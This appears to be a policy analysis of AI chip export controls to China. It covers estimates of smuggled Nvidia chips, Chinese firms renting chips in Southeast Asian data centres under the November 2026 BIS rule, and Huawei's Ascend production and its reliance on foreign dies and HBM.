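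| Year | Estimate | Chips, median | H100-equivalents, median and 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

*Source: Epoch AI; Grunewald and Fist.*

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed a newer mix of chips. It assumed that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100.

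The rough agreement between the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI's chip data, Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sellers, and all three relied on many of the same news stories. A single story can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public. A new case adds to the known total, but it is also a sign that investigators are finding more of what exists, so a model that adds the case without raising the detection rate will overestimate the total.

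Earlier forecasts were far lower than later estimates. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected only hundreds of restricted chips to reach China in 2023. For 2025 they forecast 5,500, with a 95 percent range of 150 to 200,000, if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new measures. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 50 times as high and lies outside that range. Smuggling may have grown faster than expected, or the later estimates may be too high, and either would be a reason for some distrust of the ranges stated in this field.

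### What purchase and shipping records show

Some researchers look for individual chips in documents instead of modelling a total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

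The university chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips. Adding the university purchases brings the total C4ADS documented to about 500, or around a thousandth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. An earlier study of export records by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found only six shipments, worth $642,060.

These records give a minimum because they cover only transactions with documents that identify the goods. A search for Nvidia model numbers will miss servers that a smuggler has labeled as tea or toys. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, do not have to publish their contracts as public universities do. C4ADS also searched only about six months of procurement records and counted only chips that the documents named. It concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

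Even the lower bound is somewhat uncertain. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* includes among its examples a Shanghai university's request for two A800s and ten gaming cards, for which it had not yet awarded a contract, and a state institute's purchase of four A100s. Chinese companies could import A100s legally until October 2022, so a reseller could have held them in stock since then. Nvidia raised this objection in 2024, when Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders. The company said the tenders specified products that had been widely available before the restrictions, and that these were "a negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used old stock. Old stock could explain the A100s but not the Blackwell chips that dominate the estimates for 2025, because Nvidia never sold Blackwell chips legally in China.

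*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs totals, which can reveal shipments that individual records miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Unlike goods in the Russian trade, which left Europe and never reached the country named on their papers, these goods reached China but did not appear as servers in Malaysia's records. Smugglers would have good reason to misdescribe servers leaving Malaysia, but less reason to do so when they arrive in China, since Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

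If the missing $3.2 billion of goods were all AI servers like those in the Super Micro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country alone, which is probably too high. China generally records imports by where the goods were made, so servers made in Malaysia and lawfully sold through Singapore would add to the gap, as would ordinary servers without AI chips. The gap is still the most useful check on the other estimates, because it doesn't depend on which cases journalists and prosecutors found.

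### Megaspeed, usable capacity and 2026

Nvidia also disputes the Megaspeed figure. It later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, according to Grunewald, but it has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the simplified calculation should exclude Megaspeed, which lowers the result from 612,000 to about 435,000.

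Two unnamed people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. That claimed total is larger than the number of chips on Epoch AI's list, but nobody knows how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's known purchases.

A count of smuggled chips also overstates how much computing they provide. Some will have failed by now, and Nvidia does not service them. Engineers in China may be able to repair them, but there is little public evidence on whether they can. ChinaTalk doubts that all of the chips would work well in large clusters.

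None of these estimates covers 2026, but smuggling has continued, at least on a small scale. In June, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another falsely described shipment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The $300 million case against Greg Lui is too recent to be on Epoch AI's list. His servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Popa's *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (2026).

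Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes a newer kind of evidence, traces of Blackwell chips that researchers found in Chinese AI models. These traces may show which chips a developer used, but they are weak evidence of smuggling because the developer could have rented the chips abroad.

Epoch AI thought that looser US controls and the break-up of several large schemes might reduce smuggling in 2026. But legal sales have replaced few of the smuggled chips so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025, with less than a tenth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

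### Evidence that would narrow the range

A trial in the Super Micro case could establish how many of the servers reached China, and Nvidia could publish its count of Megaspeed's chips and their locations. Either would improve the starting total but reveal little about undiscovered schemes.

The detection rate matters most, and serial numbers would be the best way to measure it. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 200 smuggled servers held by buyers and resellers across China, then traced each server to its first buyer through the manufacturers' sales records. If 50 came from schemes already on Epoch AI's list, the detection rate would be about 25 percent; if 150 did, it would be 75 percent, and the estimated total of smuggled chips would be far smaller. The sample would have to be reasonably random, which is difficult when the sellers choose whom to talk to. Chinese law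 and an agreement between the two governments also limit what BIS can investigate inside China, according to Grunewald and Fist.

Records from outside China would be easier to get. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report serial numbers and new locations whenever more than 100 restricted chips move or change hands abroad within three months. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes digital shipping documents and approved carriers that report to BIS. Smugglers would file false reports or none, but officials would have a list of where the chips were supposed to be and could visit a random sample of those places to estimate what share was missing.

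## Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting time on them in a foreign data centre, sending its training data there and downloading the finished model. By November 2026, renting may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling had.

### Why renting was lawful

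US export rules apply mainly to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. When a company rents computing power, the chips stay where they are and still belong to their owner. The customer sends in data and gets back results, but no instructions for making the chips. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its rules did not cover computing power supplied this way, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions came years before the first controls on AI chips.

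A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy the chips, so the chips usually had a non-Chinese owner who rented them to a Chinese company. Licence requirements also applied to AI training for certain military and intelligence purposes, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026). In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict cloud access as well.

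### Who rents, and how much

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. DayOne, a Singapore operator with large sites in Johor, Malaysia, depends heavily on such tenants. One customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance, provided 69 percent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026 (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). In October DayOne secured about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor.

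The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company that planned to train models for finance and scientific research. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS began to map how Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

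The total is uncertain because tenants rarely disclose their contracts. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. These figures include all kinds of data centres, so they are a poor measure of the number of AI chips. Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

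The South China Morning Post put the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews. The 2026 figure is about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled by the end of 2025. If 1 million is 23 percent of the total, China must also have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at home, about 80 percent more than Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Growth that fast is possible, but Chinese factories or smugglers would have to supply many more chips.

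### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried to limit rented computing power in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for favoured destinations such as Japan, Taiwan and Germany, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. For certain sales under these exceptions, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips or rent out their computing power outside the favoured destinations, according to a summary on JD Supra. If the shipments totalled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment left. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the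 rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. SIA (2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and disputed the government's claim that it would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. Allied governments also objected. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure for the next eighteen months whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

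### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI".

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions | Countries restricted before 2025, plus five more |
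| Rented computing power | Some buyers certify that they will not rent it out beyond favoured destinations | Licence for chips in data centres that supply a significant amount to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Model weights | Controlled for the most advanced closed models | Control removed |
| Enforcement | None | In force since 19 November |

*Sources: BIS; Cleary Gottlieb; JD Supra; Morrison Foerster; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.*

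Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The location of the data centre makes no difference, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the limits as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. The rule also covers computing power that these companies get indirectly through a reseller. The usual exemption for foreign products with little US content does not apply, so a covered US chip remains controlled after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

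BIS kept the control on the chips themselves and added a condition about their use, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later switches to Chinese customers, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main penalty seems to be losing access to new chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has the servers it needs.

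Officials will review applications case by case, whereas BIS presumes that it will refuse direct sales to China of any chip much stronger than the H200. A Chinese company could therefore in principle get permission to use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia that it could not buy. How much the rule restricts will depend on how officials use their discretion.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media site shows each user. BIS exempted them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on them. The exemption is also hard to police, because the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model. An operator can identify its customer from company records, but to learn what the customer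 is computing, it must take the customer's word or monitor the work.

### The threshold and linked data centres

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, drawing about one megawatt. Roughly 300 of the newer Blackwell B200s reach the same limit. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be more than seven times the limit. Garcia Herrero writes that the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, though one that rents only a small part of its capacity to Chinese companies could stay below it.

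A cluster just under the limit is far too small to train a leading model. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. But a company could use such a cluster to adapt an existing model or run one for users, and it might rent several.

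BIS tried to prevent this by adding up the computing power of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The test works well for large training runs because the chips must repeatedly exchange results during training. An operator that splits one run across several sites therefore has to connect them, which brings them under the test.

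Other work is easier to divide. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, in unconnected data centres. It uses some to answer users' questions, some to generate training data and the rest for separate experiments. Each site is below the limit, and nothing links the sites under the test as Morrison Foerster describes it, yet the company has 7,000 chips. No operator would know the total unless the company disclosed it.

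The rule covers indirect access, but the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so an intermediary may be able to hide the real user. A Thai operator could rent a cluster to a Singapore company that resells the time to a customer in Shanghai. As with smuggled servers, the operator would see only its own customer. A false customer is even easier to arrange for rentals than for smuggling, because nobody has to repack or ship anything and no server goes missing for an inspector to notice. The operator does have usage logs and payment records, which might reveal the real user if anyone examined them.

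### Five more countries and the foundries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. A draft reported a few days earlier had also named South Africa and Norway, even though Norway was one of the AI Diffusion Rule's favoured destinations.

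Companies do not need this licence if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States. In return, exporters must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exception is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to divert chips. That may be true of the large cloud companies, but the smuggler in the Hao Global case was a Texas company. The exception also covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese customers from Malaysia would still seem to need a licence.

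The rule also covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know what a chip is for, and the designer might misdescribe it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore introduced a presumption that logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, are controlled data-centre chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome this presumption. One depended on the designer having approved or authorised status. The others generally required the foundry or an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, far below the 80 billion in an H100.

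The November rule leaves fewer of these options for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence. Those places now include the five countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to set up a design firm in Singapore and order its chips from a foundry in Taiwan. Genuine Singaporean and Malaysian designers face the same obstacle.

### Objections and the government's reply

Operators object mainly to the burden of checking customers. An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said operators would have to establish who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the computing power and whether anyone passes it on. The source expected project delays and an advantage for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can use the exception for US companies. Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might switch to Chinese chips, which would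 help Nvidia's competitors.

Malaysia has the most to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment between 2021 and November 2026, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026). *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing in both existing and new data centres. In *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project says that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is one anonymous source, and some of that capacity might never have been built even without the restrictions, because operators had reserved electricity early to fix the price.

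The governments concerned have mostly avoided open opposition. Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, but also asked US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Malaysia told its data centres to comply and is considering a law to supervise them. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host or serve them. BIS has given these governments a strong reason to cooperate by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

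The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable" and advises companies to comment on the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force, so the chip industry's 2025 complaint about consultation applies at least as well to this rule. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before.

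The government replies that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese company already needed a licence to own these chips abroad, and a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the company owns. That argument is convincing for training, but the answer to the complaints about cost is weaker. BIS can point out that it has required licences rather than banned the trade, and has exempted recommender systems. Even so, a data centre in Johor with no Chinese customers still has to wait for a licence that an American competitor nearby does not need.

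It is too early to measure the rule's effect. In the week before BIS published it, Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Reuters, so rentals may have risen at first. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says Washington can enforce its controls on computing power or bargain over them with China, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two. The current US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before existing services must have their licences.

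## China's own AI chips and the foreign inputs behind them

Chinese companies that smuggle or rent Nvidia's chips can lose access when enforcement improves, and the Chinese government wants them to buy domestic chips instead. Huawei makes most of these. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than its median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Huawei also needs foreign inputs, some of which it obtained in much the same way as the smugglers obtained their servers.

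Several companies contribute to an AI chip. Engineers design it with specialised software. A foundry prints the design many times on a silicon disc called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A packaging company then joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from another supplier. US controls cover parts of every step.

### Design software

Chip designers use software to arrange billions of transistors and to find errors before manufacturing. Three companies supply most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German owner but does much of its work in the United States. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so these companies need a licence to supply it. Most other Chinese designers can buy the software. In May 2025 BIS ordered the three companies to stop supplying China, but it withdrew the order in July as part of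 a trade truce.

Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed their own design tools for 14-nanometre chips and older generations. It has since designed more advanced chips, so the export control has evidently not stopped its design work, whether it uses domestic software, old copies of foreign software or both.

### Printing small features without EUV

Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, the largest in China. SMIC's most advanced processes are in the 7-nanometre class. The number is an industry label for a generation of technology and does not match the size of any part of a transistor.

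A foundry projects each layer of the design onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how close together it can print parallel lines:

smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the lens focuses light, and *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process but cannot be lower than 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their half-pitch in a single exposure cannot go below about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can reach about 10 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it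 to ship one to China.

SMIC gets past the DUV limit by patterning the same layer repeatedly. To make lines 40 nanometres apart, for example, a foundry can print lines 80 nanometres apart, coat their sides with a thin film, and then remove the lines. The film remains as two thin walls for every original line, and the walls are 40 nanometres apart. Repeating the process would halve the distance to 20 nanometres. Further exposures cut the walls into the shapes the circuit needs.

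Each round of patterning takes machine time and adds coating and etching steps, so a factory finishes fewer wafers with the same equipment. It also makes it more likely that a particle or a misalignment of a few nanometres will ruin a die. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process, and compared it with a chip made with TSMC's N6, which dates from 2020. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, but it needs far more repeated patterning, costs more and is less mature. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at about half that of the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

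Large AI dies suffer most from defects. If a wafer has *D* defects per unit of area at random positions, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is roughly:

yield = e^(−*DA*)

Huawei probably made the dies in its newer Ascend 950 chip smaller to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 percent for the dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. A standard wafer holds roughly 80 dies for the 910C, of which about 14 would work, or 140 for the 950, of which about 50 would work. These estimates depend on the assumed 70 percent yield, and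 designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ widely. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. The figures may differ partly because the first is for capacity and the second is for output.

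Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for this capacity, and they consider the shortage a more immediate problem than the quality of Chinese designs. Huawei may have enough capacity. At 50 working dies per wafer and two dies per chip, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month, well below even the lower estimate. Huawei's phone chips are also made on these production lines, and smaller designers may have to wait behind Huawei.

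A second foundry, Hua Hong, can reportedly now make 7-nanometre-class chips, but heise online, in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026), expects only several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Expansion also depends on equipment, and SMIC said in November that some of its orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive, according to Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*. Strong global demand for chipmaking machines could explain much of that wait.

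### Buying the machines

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of machines for making advanced chips but allow many sales of machines for making older chips, and some machines can make both. An affiliate that is not on the Entity List may also be able to order a machine that a listed factory cannot. A US House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Most of these purchases were legal.

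The three countries' rules also differ. One step in stacking chips is etching vertical holes through the silicon. Epoch AI lists the machines that the American company Lam Research makes for this step as controlled, and those made by Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. Some American equipment went to SMIC through South Korea, and in February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials about $252 million for shipping it without the necessary licences.

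China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, and thinks SMIC will remain at a 5-nanometre equivalent or worse until then.

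### The dies TSMC made

TSMC could not legally make AI chips for Huawei after the US rules of 2020, but it made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through it in 2024. CSIS has estimated that Huawei got more than 2 million dies, enough for a million of its Ascend 910C chips if none failed in packaging. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei, but a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies next to high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

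Huawei obtained dies from TSMC by the method Richard Müller had used to buy computers for the Soviet bloc. The supplier was told accurately what the goods were but misled about who the customer was. The dies were more useful to Huawei than finished Nvidia chips of the same value would have been, because Huawei could sell its own product and improve its software while SMIC was still learning to make the dies. BIS's 2025 foundry rule, which presumes that advanced dies are controlled, is meant to prevent this from happening again. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

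### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main limit on Huawei's production, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers make it by thinning several memory dies, stacking them and connecting them through vertical holes, so a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. When BIS announced controls on HBM in December 2024, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron made nearly all of it.

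Chinese companies had prepared for the controls by stockpiling HBM. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the last months of 2024, and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so all 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses. Importing HBM into China was still generally legal then, although supplying it to Huawei required a licence. The controls therefore began to limit Huawei's output only as its stock ran down. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

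Smugglers have found a way to bring more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China. US rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but whether they restrict a package that combines memory with a processor depends on the processor's performance. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information about a chip design firm that makes processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages are shipped to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

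A Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), cost about $4,000, compared with several hundred dollars a year earlier. The increase is a sign of scarcity, although memory prices have also risen worldwide. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it shows how HBM can get past export controls but not how much does. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules.

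Stan reports that Huawei also told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei plans to launch the chip in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Stan's account is right, Huawei's newest domestic chip will depend on controlled foreign parts, and some customers will have to arrange to smuggle them in.

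China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to replace these imports. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Epoch AI, expects it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But in late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Huawei plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), though a design does not show that anyone can manufacture it in quantity.

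### Packaging

Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and US controls do not restrict most of the equipment. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese company can still import the machines that align and bond wafers, attach single dies to a wafer, and inspect the result. China accounted for about 27 percent of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

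Huawei intends to use this strength to make up for SMIC's weakness. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a processor across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, so more transistors fit into the same area. Huawei has applied it to a phone chip and reports 54 percent higher density. Applying it to an AI chip is harder because the dies are several times larger and the chip gives off far more heat. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, more advanced dies.

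### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 covers three kinds of Ascend chip, with memory from four sources. The 950PR uses memory that is slower than HBM and probably comes from CXMT. It suits the part of running a model that processes the user's prompt. The 950DT uses HBM for work that needs more data per operation.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
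| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

*Source: Epoch AI. The H100-equivalents for each row are calculated from its conversion rates.*

More than 40 percent of this capacity depends on foreign HBM, and only about 14 percent on Chinese HBM. The stockpile also lasted longer because smuggled HBM replaced some of it in 2025. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative because it infers the volume from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. If CXMT is still as far from volume production as Downing reports, the figure for Chinese HBM is probably too high. The total is more reliable because it matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

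Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's AI chip production, which would leave roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents for Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and the other Chinese designers combined. Cambricon's output must be smaller than that, and Nvidia's is at least a hundred times Cambricon's.

### Slower chips in larger groups

How Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's depends on the measure. The Ascend 950 performs about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, which is common for running trained models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but Huawei's favourable comparisons use 4-bit operations, which those older Nvidia chips do not support directly.

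The gap is smaller for work limited by memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second, and Nvidia's B300 can move 8. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide about the same bandwidth per dollar.

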